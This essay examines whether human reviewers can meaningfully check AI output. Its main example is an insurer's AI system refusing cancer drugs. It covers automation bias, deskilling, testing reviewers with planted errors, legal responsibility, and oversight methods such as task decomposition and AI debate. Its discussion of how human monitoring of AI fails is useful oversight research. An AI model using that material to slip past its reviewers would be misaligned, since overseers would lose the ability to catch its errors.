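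Experience raised both the rate at which tutors caught errors (d) and the rate at which they overrode correct outputs (f). When a system is right 80% of the time, d must be more than four times f for review to improve accuracy. The tutors' scepticism would have helped if the system had been less accurate.

Research experience seems to have a similar effect on doctors. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* reports that physicians who had led research projects were better at recognising exaggerated claims in abstracts, but tended to be too critical of sound abstracts. An insurer that praised its reviewers only for the errors they caught would encourage them to be too critical as well.

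People can also recognise the right answer and still act on the wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) classified breast images and chose how to manage each patient, with risk estimates from a language model. When the estimate was wrong but a resident classified the image correctly, the resident still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. Residents chose the right management after a wrong classification in only 4.3% of evaluations. Those who classified the image correctly knew enough to reject the estimate, and no manager was punishing them for doing so, because the study was a simulation.

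Evidence on language models and seniority is limited. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic physicians and found no significant difference in how much intermediate and senior doctors benefited from the models, but noted that the sample may have been too small to detect one. It also left out junior doctors, who seem most likely to show a difference.

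### Years in practice and old knowledge

Doctors' knowledge also goes out of date. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice.

| As years in practice increased | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Performance fell on every measure | 32 |
| Performance fell on some measures and didn't change on others | 13 |
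| Performance rose at first and later fell | 2 |
| Performance didn't change | 13 |
| Performance rose on some or all measures | 2 |

All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that older doctors knew less. The evidence about patients' health was weaker. In the study that Choudhry and colleagues considered the strongest of seven such studies, mortality among 39,007 heart attack patients rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, but the margin of error included zero.

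These findings don't show that practice makes doctors worse, because older doctors also trained at a different time, and comparing them with younger colleagues can't separate the effect of a long career from that of an older education. The review's searches also ended in 2004, and medical education may have improved since. Still, the results give an insurer reason to ask when its oncologist last studied the mutations that matter for lung cancer drugs, as well as how long she has practised.

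The number of cases a reviewer has seen may be a more useful measure of experience than years of work. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* tested 263 doctors in training at 11 Japanese hospitals on five written cases. The quality of their answers rose quickly over the first 100 to 200 patients they had seen and more slowly after that. If reviewers learn in a similar way, someone with 200 relevant cases and good feedback could be nearly as useful as someone with 2,000. Rare mutations are an exception, because a doctor may need to see thousands of patients to meet a few who have one.

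### Losing skill through using AI

Experienced people might also lose their skills when an AI system does part of the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

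A plausible explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to point out polyps and searched less carefully when it was off. But this was an observational study without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could also explain the fall. After the introduction, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of colonoscopies *with* AI, also below the earlier rate, which is one reason to suspect such a change. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if the AI caused it, the effect could have been small. The study also didn't measure whether the doctors recovered after a few weeks of unaided work.

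Beginners who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices looking for badly written requirements in software descriptions found fewer of them with ChatGPT's help than without it. People normally improve between a first and a second round of such work, but those who began with ChatGPT improved less. Companies that train new reviewers only on files that already contain an AI recommendation may produce reviewers who still have little judgement after years of experience.

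To make up for lost practice, an insurer could have its oncologist decide perhaps one file in ten before she sees the system's output, and encourage her to keep treating patients. Her unaided decisions would also help show whether her skill is declining.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A deployer can also measure directly how well reviewers catch errors, as airports do by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images. Screeners learn their results at once, which gives them the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. EU aviation rules require X-ray operators to pass a standard image test before they start work and to requalify at least every three years, with requalification based partly on their performance at work.

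An insurer could do something similar.

1. Independent specialists choose past cases on whose right answer they agree, and remove the patients' identities.
2. They attach a wrong AI recommendation to some of the cases, preferably one that the system really produced.
3. The insurer mixes these cases into the ordinary queue without marking them.
4. It records the share of planted errors that each reviewer overrides, and has a specialist check a sample of her other overrides to see how many were mistaken.
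5. It compares the two rates with the system's current error rate. A reviewer whose overrides do more harm than good gets training or different cases, and takes the test again.
6. Everyone requalifies at fixed intervals and after any major update to the system.

Thirty planted errors would be enough to tell the expert in the earlier illustration from the non-expert. If the expert catches 18 (60%), her true rate is plausibly between 41% and 77%, and if the non-expert catches 6 (20%), his is plausibly between 8% and 39%. Mistaken overrides are harder to measure because they are rarer. To distinguish reliably between a reviewer who overrides 2% of correct outputs and one who overrides 5%, the insurer would need each to review roughly 600 correct outputs. The specialist would have to check only the thirty or so cases in which the reviewer disagreed with the system, because a reviewer who agrees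 with a correct output hasn't overridden it.

The test should score what reviewers decide as well as what they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they rarely revised their own ratings. If an insurer asked its oncologist only whether a refusal looked doubtful, she might score well even if she then signed the refusal.

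### Weaknesses of planted errors

People find it harder to notice rare things. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half of the recommendations are wrong would therefore make reviewers look better than they are. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

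To avoid this, the insurer can plant errors about as rarely as real ones occur, but then the test is slow. If an oncologist reads 24 files a day and 5% of them are planted errors, she will take 25 working days to see 30 planted errors. At 1%, she will take 125 days, and someone may have updated the system by then. The insurer can reasonably plant errors more often to compare reviewers with each other, as long as it doesn't treat their scores as their true catch rates.

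Some cases have no agreed answer. If two good oncologists disagree about a drug, marking a reviewer wrong for agreeing with one of them shows only that the insurer adopted the other's opinion. Leaving out all disputed cases makes the test fairer but easier than the job. *EduPanel* dealt with this by determining the right answers in five different ways, and the experts' ability to detect errors held up under all five. If a reviewer's score depends heavily on which specialist wrote the answers, the insurer shouldn't use it to disqualify her.

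Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Obviously absurd recommendations are easy to catch, but the dangerous ones come with plausible reasons and concern things that doctors often miss themselves. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice was especially damaging on X-rays that human readers are known to struggle with, such as those with abnormalities hidden behind the heart. Testing reviewers on the system's real past errors is more realistic, but only errors that somebody has already caught are available, so a reviewer could do well on all of them and still miss the kind that nobody has caught yet.

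The insurer also has an interest in the results. It could plant only wrongful approvals, and so select reviewers who are good at saving it money. A regulator or an independent medical body should choose the cases, or at least inspect them. It should also check that managers don't warn reviewers when a test is under way.

### Credentials, experience and test results compared

| | Credential | Experience | Tested performance |
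|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | She met a professional standard on the day of the exam | She has done this kind of work and probably seen some unusual cases | She caught a certain share of known errors by this system |
| What it leaves open | Whether her knowledge is current and whether she can review AI output | Whether she learned anything from the work | Whether she would catch kinds of error that nobody planted |
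| When it goes out of date | As the field changes | As the field changes, or when she stops practising | When the system changes or her skill fades |
| Who can check it | Anyone with access to a register | Mainly her employers | Someone who has cases with known answers |
| How a deployer can abuse it | By hiring licensed people who don't read the files | By counting years of signing refusals | By making the test easy or one-sided |

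Tested performance is better evidence than certification or years of experience because it measures the reviewer's actual task. If a board-certified oncologist with twenty years' experience catches fewer errors than a younger colleague, and the test was fair and long enough, the insurer should assign the difficult refusals to the younger colleague so that fewer patients get the wrong decision.

Testing alone is not enough, though. Suppose the clerk learns from repeated tests that the system wrongly refuses drugs when a certain mutation appears in the report, and begins to catch 80% of the planted errors. That is useful, and the insurer should let her flag these refusals. But she has learned only the errors in the test. If a new drug creates another exception, the oncologist might work that out from knowledge of cancer that the clerk doesn't have. A credential is therefore a sensible minimum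 for reviewing refusals of cancer treatment, because it covers a much wider range of knowledge than thirty planted cases can.

Experience is most useful for deciding whom to test and train first, especially if the insurer measures it by relevant cases with known outcomes rather than by years. For low-stakes checks that don't require medical knowledge, such as whether a policy had lapsed, the insurer could drop the other two requirements and let anyone who passes the test do the work.

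## Who is responsible when the reviewer could not judge the case?

An insurer may still give the lung cancer file to someone who would fail any fair test. Suppose the clerk gets it. The AI system has skipped a scanned letter containing the pathology report that named the mutation. The clerk opens the letter but doesn't know what the report means. She confirms that the patient hasn't tried the cheaper drug and signs the refusal, which has only her name on it. By the time the patient wins an appeal, the cancer has spread.

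Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly agreed that people deserve blame for a bad outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. An oncologist whose manager ignores her opinion lacks control. The clerk lacks knowledge, even if her employer lets her reverse any refusal, because to her this drug refusal looked like all the correct ones she had signed that day.

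### Blame for not knowing

Ignorance is a poor excuse if a person could easily have avoided it. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know about the danger because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the harmful act from an earlier "benighting act", in which a person fails to learn something or makes it harder to learn. The doctor means well when he treats the baby, so any blame has to start with his failure to read the journal.

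A reviewer's benighting act, the one that leaves her unable to judge the case, might be skipping a training course, accepting work she knows she can't do, or signing without asking for help. A general physician who notices an unfamiliar mutation and signs anyway is a clear example, and so is a manager who never asks whether his clerks can read a pathology report.

Smith also asked whether the later harm adds to the blame. Suppose two physicians skip the same course on lung cancer drugs, and only one receives a file in which the material matters. They were equally careless, and luck explains the difference in results. A court will usually deal only with the physician whose patient came to harm. An insurer that wants to protect patients should correct both, preferably before either gets such a file.

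Other philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, have raised a problem with this kind of reasoning. If the doctor sincerely believed that the journal could wait, he was ignorant about that too, and blaming him for this belief requires a still earlier mistake. On this view, he is to blame only if at some point he did something he knew was wrong, which may be rare. Critics reply that he is to blame if a reasonable doctor would have known better. The clerk's case doesn't depend on who is right, because she knows that she can't interpret a pathology report.

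But suppose she couldn't refuse the assignment. She told her manager that she couldn't judge cancer cases, and he replied that anyone who didn't clear the day's files would lose their job. She asked for help and got none. If she needed the income, she had little choice but to accept the task, so it is hard to treat her acceptance as the mistake that makes her ignorance culpable. The manager knew that she couldn't judge the file and could have sent it to someone else, so he meets both conditions for blame.

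She is still responsible for what she signs. If the form reads "I have reviewed the medical evidence and find the treatment unnecessary", she knows this is false, whatever the mutation means for the treatment. The threat to her job makes the false statement more forgivable, but the patient may still rely on it. If the form read "policy details checked, medical evidence not reviewed", she could sign it honestly, and anyone who opened the file would see that nobody had judged the medical evidence.

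### Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority

English judges considered a case about an inexperienced doctor that oddly resembles Smith's example. Martin Wilsher was born very prematurely in 1978 and needed extra oxygen. According to *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, an online case summary, a junior doctor had to put a catheter into an artery so that an electronic monitor could measure the oxygen in the baby's blood. The doctor put it into a vein by mistake, which made the monitor's readings too low.

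According to PolyU's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988*, a teaching page from a Hong Kong university, the junior doctor asked the registrar, a more senior doctor, to check his work. Both realised that something was wrong with the readings, but neither saw that the X-ray showed the catheter in the vein. The registrar then replaced it with another catheter in the same vein. The baby received too much oxygen and developed an eye condition that left him nearly blind.

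In 1986 the Court of Appeal had to decide what standard of care to expect of the junior. Two of the three judges, Mustill and Glidewell, held that his inexperience did not lower it. Mustill tied the standard to the post, comparing the junior with a competent holder of his job in that specialised unit. Glidewell said that the law judged a learner by the same standard as more experienced colleagues, but added that an inexperienced doctor who asks a senior for advice when he needs it will very probably have done his duty. *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions* also discusses this qualification.

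The junior had done this, so the court did not find him negligent. The registrar did not have that excuse, and the health authority was responsible for his negligence under *vicarious liability*, the rule that an employer pays for harm its employees carelessly cause at work.

The third judge, Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, thought the majority's standard was unfair to juniors. A doctor can only gain the experience a post requires by working in it, so he does nothing wrong by accepting it. Browne-Wilkinson would have asked only whether the junior had been as careful as a doctor with his qualifications and experience could be. If the hospital had not provided doctors skilled enough for the treatment it offered, the authority itself might be at fault.

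His formal dissent was about causation. At least five things, including excess oxygen, could have caused the blindness, and he thought nobody had shown which one did. The House of Lords agreed with him on causation in 1988 and ordered a new trial, without deciding what standard applied to juniors.

The judges disagreed less about the authority's responsibility than about the junior's. A later Court of Appeal ruling, *Robertson v Nottingham Health Authority*, cites Browne-Wilkinson for the authority's duty to engage competent staff and notes that Glidewell agreed with him. It describes the duty to set up a proper system of care as "non-delegable", meaning that the authority still answers for it after giving the work to someone else. Under either view, then, the patient may be able to recover from the institution, but under Browne-Wilkinson's a court would not also have to call the junior negligent.

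### What counts as the reviewer's job

If a court applied the majority's rule to an insurer's AI review, it would compare the clerk with a competent person in her post. A competent claims clerk doesn't know which mutations make a cancer drug useless, so this clerk wouldn't be negligent. If the insurer had given her the title "clinical reviewer", she probably would be. The rule might therefore encourage insurers to give untrained people modest titles.

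Judges have partly closed this gap by considering the task a person performs as well as the post they hold. In the Court of Appeal case *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), a 25-year-old junior doctor saw a feverish one-year-old at about 5:20 in the morning, diagnosed a cold-like infection and sent the child home. The child had meningitis, and was left deaf and with learning difficulties.

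The trial judge decided that the doctor wasn't negligent in missing the physical signs, because they were subtle and needed a more experienced doctor to spot them. But the parents had called for help because the child's eyes were rolling, and they would have said so if the doctor had asked what made them come in the middle of the night. She believed that parents always volunteer anything so frightening. The appeal judges found her negligent for not asking, because taking a history is a basic skill for hospital doctors at every level.

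This distinction works well for AI review. The clerk shouldn't have to recognise the mutation, but she could be expected to notice that the file contained a medical letter the system hadn't read, and to ask whether anyone had looked at it. She may have a greater duty than other clerks if she knows about the fault. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains that English law takes account of a person's relevant knowledge beyond the ordinary, although extra experience on a CV doesn't raise the standard.

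The meningitis case also shows how a lawsuit can concentrate on the last person to act. The ambulance crew had recorded the rolling eyes, but their notes weren't with the papers the doctor saw. One of the appeal judges found this hard to excuse. But the family's claim didn't allege that the hospital was negligent in failing to supply the notes, so the court decided only whether the doctor should have asked.

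Asking a senior is also a limited defence. In a Scottish case from 2019, which Quarterly Medical Law Review's *George Andrews v Greater Glasgow Health Board [2019] CSOH 31* discusses, a doctor consulted the on-call consultant about a patient who later died. According to Mondaq's *consulting a consultant a doctors standalone duty of care*, the consultant had relied on an inaccurate account of how well the patient could cope at home. The judge held that the doctor still owed the patient a duty of her own. Similarly, a clerk who asks an oncologist "cheaper drug not tried, okay to refuse?" and leaves out the pathology report hasn't given the oncologist enough information to judge the case.

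Browne-Wilkinson's rule would spare an honest clerk and focus on the insurer's staffing. But to prove that the insurer had chosen unsuitable reviewers, the patient would need rosters, training records and perhaps internal emails, all of which the insurer holds. The majority's rule lets the patient base a claim on one bad decision, but only if someone in the post should have done better. *The law code of ChatGPT and artificial intelligence*, an article about surgeons and US law, explains that a hospital's liability for its staff depends on proof that they committed malpractice. If the clerk did everything a clerk could, the patient cannot rely on that kind of liability and needs a rule that holds the institution directly at fault.

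Courts should therefore combine the two rules, judging the clerk by what she could reasonably do and the insurer by what the task required. The Court of Appeal came close to this in 2017, when it said that a hospital trust is liable if the doctor it puts in a position lacks the skill for the task. Under such a rule, an AI deployer that assigns a clerk to an oncologist's task would find it hard to avoid liability by changing her job title.

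### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

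One example in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but they also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, because the automation normally did it. Public attention went largely to what the pilots did in the last few minutes.

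A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of the idea because investigators published a lot about it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier path each time it changed the label, so it couldn't predict where she was going, and its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians walking across the road outside a crossing. When it finally detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for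 false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. But the board also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation causes. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked its video of them at work. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of such tests, as contributing factors.

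Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

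Elish's idea only partly fits this case, because Vasquez was not innocent. Anyone would know to watch the road, and she could have braked. Yet Uber put one person in a dull job that was likely to make her inattentive, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and faced no criminal charge. It is reasonable to blame her for using her phone and still think Uber was treated too leniently.

The insurer's clerk would be a purer case, because Vasquez could have prevented the death by paying attention, while the clerk could study the file carefully and still refuse the drug. If the insurer dismissed the clerk and said it had dealt with "human error", it could go on using the same system with another clerk.

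### Someone who understands the system and the responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for people to really control an autonomous system. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to people. An insurance system that skips the pathology report fails this condition.

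The *tracing* condition concerns responsibility. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to

- understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understand that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. In the insurer's case, nobody does, because the necessary understanding is spread across several people. The clerk doesn't understand the system's medical mistakes. The claims manager knows people will hold him responsible, but he thinks the software reads the whole file. An engineer at the developer knows it skips scanned letters, but she thinks the insurer's reviewers are responsible for catching whatever it misses.

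The insurer could fix this by making its medical director responsible for the system, having the developer explain its known faults to him, and letting him suspend it. He would need to know enough to see that a clerk can't catch the serious mistakes, but he wouldn't have to review every file.

A deployer could also abuse the condition by appointing a "head of responsible AI" who attends a briefing and signs a document but has no budget. Her title would make her a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she could not control. The tracing condition should therefore apply together with the ordinary requirement of control, so that the person who understands the system can also change how the insurer uses it. Even then, requiring only one well-informed person in a large company is a low standard. A medical director could meet the condition and still knowingly leave the clerk in place, which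 would make it easier to assign blame but would not make the next patient safer.

### Rulings on unchecked AI output

Courts have dealt most often with lawyers who file documents citing cases that an AI system invented. These lawyers are reviewers too, but unlike the clerk, nearly all of them could have found the mistake within minutes by looking up the citation.

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two such matters together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Ayinde*, a very junior barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied having used AI improperly, and the judges didn't believe her account. They said her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start any, partly because she seemed to be working beyond her competence and there were unanswered questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. They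 referred her to the barristers' regulator. They also warned that in future cases they would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had met their responsibilities.

The judges thus held her to a barrister's standard, as the majority in *Wilsher* would have done, but gave weight to Browne-Wilkinson's concern when they chose the consequences. This seems right for someone who knew how to check a citation and didn't. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. The judges were unsympathetic to an expert who had deferred to an amateur.

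US courts have divided the consequences in different ways. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a lawyer used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm without telling them where it came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about 9 of the 27 were wrong. The retired judge who handled the matter for the court ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and declined to penalise the individual lawyers.

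Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama instead reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one had used ChatGPT. She didn't punish their firm because she found that it had taken reasonable precautions. Both outcomes are defensible, because in California the error passed through two firms with no effective check, while the Alabama firm had warned its lawyers and some of them ignored the warning. An insurer shouldn't expect the same leniency if it gives its clerk a warning the clerk can't follow, such as "check that the AI's medical reasoning is correct".

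Medicine has produced complaints but few rulings. *Augmentation or erosion?* relays a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reported that the body handling negligence claims for the health service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, and that the doctors' regulator had received referrals about misuse of AI. None of these accusations yet shows how a court would treat a reviewer who lacked the knowledge to disagree.

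### Dividing responsibility for the refusal

In the cancer case, assume the clerk warned her manager, who told her to sign anyway. The insurer's oncologist worked only on appeals. The developer knew its software skipped scanned letters and mentioned it deep in the manual.

| Rule | Clerk | Manager | Insurer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable ignorance | Little blame, unless she claimed to have judged the medicine | Most blame, since he knew she couldn't | Its leaders are to blame if they never asked who was reviewing | Some blame for a poor warning |
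| Wilsher majority | Compared with a competent person in her post; probably cleared because she asked for help | Compared with a competent manager; probably negligent | Pays for its employees' negligence | Needs a separate claim |
| Browne-Wilkinson | Compared with a careful person of her training; cleared | His choice is evidence against the insurer | At fault for supplying an unqualified reviewer | Needs a separate claim |
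| Tracing condition | Can't answer for medical errors she doesn't understand | Could answer if he learned how the system fails | Must give someone the necessary knowledge and role | Must pass on what it knows and accept its share |
| Moral crumple zone | Takes the blame | Escapes | Keeps the system and replaces the clerk | Escapes |

The crumple zone describes a failure to allocate blame fairly. Under the other rules, the clerk shouldn't carry most of the responsibility here. Those rules differ more in the behavior they encourage.

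A rule based on culpable ignorance encourages people to ask questions, but it may also encourage them to avoid recording the answers. A manager who has read the clerk's warning is in a worse position than one who told his staff not to put such warnings in writing. Courts can discourage this by treating deliberate avoidance of knowledge as harshly as knowledge.

The majority's rule in Wilsher encourages reviewers to pass difficult cases upwards. If asking protects the clerk and failing to ask could ruin her, she may refer every file, leaving the oncologist too little time to read any of them properly. Under Browne-Wilkinson's rule, the clerk has less reason to refer every file, and the insurer has more reason to decide in advance which files need a specialist.

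None of these rules places much responsibility on the developer. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that when clinicians bear the liability, software companies have no incentive to make their systems work better than profitability requires. It also notes that employers usually pay the damages, but a lawsuit can still hurt a clinician's career and personal life. Regulators can remove bad doctors from practice, but there is no comparable mechanism for the companies.

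The EU has tried to make claims against producers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply by 9 December 2026, covers software. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. Even if a court presumed either point, the developer could argue that it disclosed that its system had a fault with scanned letters, and that the insurer chose a reviewer who couldn't make up for it.

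The size of the payment matters as much as who makes it. Many Americans have health insurance through an employer, and a federal law, ERISA, generally limits what they can recover from the plan to the benefit it should have paid for. Suppose such a plan's insurer wrongly refuses to cover a $200,000 drug, and one patient in ten succeeds in making it pay. The insurer then pays an average of $20,000 per wrong refusal and saves $180,000. Ignoring legal fees, fines and reputation, wrong refusals would remain profitable until the insurer had to pay ten times the drug's price in the cases it lost, so it has little reason to hire an oncologist who would find them.

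### A model of penalties for false oversight

Contracts can set such multiples in advance. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) models a company that sells expert work done with AI and promises that capable people vouch for it. The client can see that the company has assigned and trained reviewers, but not whether they would catch a mistake. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians who read knee scans with AI help, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors.

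The company can back its promise with a pledge to pay if the work fails. A company with real experts can afford a large pledge, because it will seldom have to pay, while one with a clerk and a rubber stamp would be taking a big risk. A large enough pledge therefore separates good providers from bad ones. Let v be the value of the job and θ the chance that the client can establish a failure when one occurs. To compensate the client fully on average, the pledge must be at least

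v / θ.

If an insurer hires a review company for a $100,000 job and could prove a failure half the time, the insurer needs a $200,000 pledge from the company. A failure is harder to prove when the person or program checking the work relies on the same AI model that produced it, because the check may repeat the original mistake.

The pledge must also be small enough for the company to pay and for a court to enforce. Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the actual loss. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, courts in England might enforce such a penalty if it protects a wider legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer supposes that keeping capable human reviewers could count as such an interest.

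1. If a court recognises the interest, it enforces the pledge up to a high multiple of the loss, 1 + λ. Otherwise it awards only the loss itself, a multiple of 1.
2. A court recognises the interest only if pledges of that kind would separate good providers from bad ones at the multiple the market currently expects.
3. Cases differ in how easily a client can prove a failure, so they need different multiples.

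Let m be the multiple that companies and clients expect, and F(m) the share of cases in which m is high enough for the pledge to work. The multiple that courts then enforce on average is

1 + λ·F(m),

and expectations move towards it. A stable rule is a *fixed point*, where courts enforce what the market expects. With λ = 3, Bauer's setting for England, the fixed points are 1, 1.77 and 4. If people start out expecting a multiple of 2, expectations rise to 4 and pledges can reveal who has real reviewers. If they start at 1.6, expectations fall to 1. At 1 no pledge works, because a client who can't prove every failure recovers less than its losses on average.

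In the model, a temporary shock can do permanent damage. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in January 2026, which reduces what providers can credibly promise to pay. If the most a provider can pay falls from 5 times the value of a job to 1.5 times, and cover returns after one period, the expected multiple recovers to 4. If cover returns after three or more periods, the expected multiple has fallen below 1.77 and continues to fall to 1. Bauer later adds random changes in expectations, which make recovery possible but usually very slow.

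Most of this depends on the second assumption, which is doubtful. A judge could decide that clients have a legitimate interest in competent human review simply because the AI Act requires it, without asking what the market expects. If courts always recognised the interest, they would enforce a multiple of 4 from the start and there would be no trap. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised it, and describes the model as a conditional statement about what would follow. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that doesn't make the assumptions about judges more realistic. The numbers come from calibration to legal sources. The paper discloses that Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and sells a book based on this work.

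The trap would also matter less if clients wrote better contracts. The limit on penalties applies to what a company must pay after breaking its promises, so an insurer could instead make oncologist review a separate service, with its own price, named specialists and a right to inspect their work. Bauer accepts that such terms could replace the pledge, and that the loss from a strict penalty rule is at most the cost of drafting them.

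The patient isn't a party to any of these contracts. If a review company uses a clerk after promising an oncologist, the pledge pays the insurer, which may have saved $200,000 because of the clerk's mistake and so has little reason to complain. A penalty would protect patients better if patients or a regulator could enforce it, and if it rose with the harm to patients.

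## What can be done when no available person can judge the output?

An insurer that employs no oncologist can hire one, pay an outside one or ask the patient to wait for one. These options take money or time, but qualified people exist. The problem is harder when even the best specialists can't check the AI system's output. Suppose the insurer buys a system that reads a tumour's whole genome and predicts that the costly drug won't shrink the tumour. The prediction draws on thousands of small genetic differences that no doctor has learned to interpret. An oncologist could disagree with it, but would have little more basis for doing so than the clerk. A panel of oncologists would have the same problem.

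The insurer could find out which problem it has by giving several leading specialists a sample of past cases with known outcomes and plenty of time for each. If they spot most of the system's errors, the insurer needs more people like them. If they do no better than general physicians, recruiting won't solve the problem.

### Questions that experts get wrong

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% without the questions that they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though they spent over half an hour on average with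 full access to the web.

When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the hardest questions. In February 2026, Google reported about 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human figures are for the full test, so the comparison is rough, but the models have clearly overtaken the non-experts and probably most of the experts.

Even an expert could do harm by overriding such an accurate system too often. If she is right 74% of the time, makes mistakes independently of the system and always insists on her own answer, she will correct about 4 errors per 100 questions and replace about 24 correct answers with wrong ones.

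Google could calculate the system's 94% score on GPQA Diamond only because experts had already settled the answers, so the score doesn't show that people can check the system's answers to new questions. GPQA Diamond leaves out any question that either of the two experts who checked it got wrong. Nobody has an answer key for a new tumour, and the system may be less accurate on questions that experts can't settle.

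New work also rarely comes as multiple-choice questions. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. In the organisers' own test, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company's own confidence was also unreliable, since experts judged one of the proofs it had been confident about to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. That left at least five proofs that OpenAI considered likely to be correct.

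### Splitting the work into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole output may be able to judge its parts. The insurer could ask for each refusal as a series of claims:

1. The laboratory tested the right sample.
2. The tumour has a certain mutation.
3. In trials, the drug rarely worked against that mutation.
4. The policy excludes drugs that rarely work.

A laboratory technician can check the first two claims, an oncologist the third and the clerk the fourth.

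Even a small chance of error on each step adds up, though. If an output has 50 steps and a reviewer judges each correctly 99% of the time, she has only about a 60% chance of judging them all correctly. Someone also has to check that the steps together support the conclusion.

Some outputs can't be split into parts that people can check separately. If a system bases its prediction on a pattern across thousands of genes, no single step is decisive. The system might still give a tidy list of reasons when asked, but those reasons may have little to do with how it reached the prediction.

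### Debate and criticism between AI systems

An AI system could help the reviewer find the step on which the answer depends. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the dispute should narrow to a claim small enough for the judge to check. The method depends on it being harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

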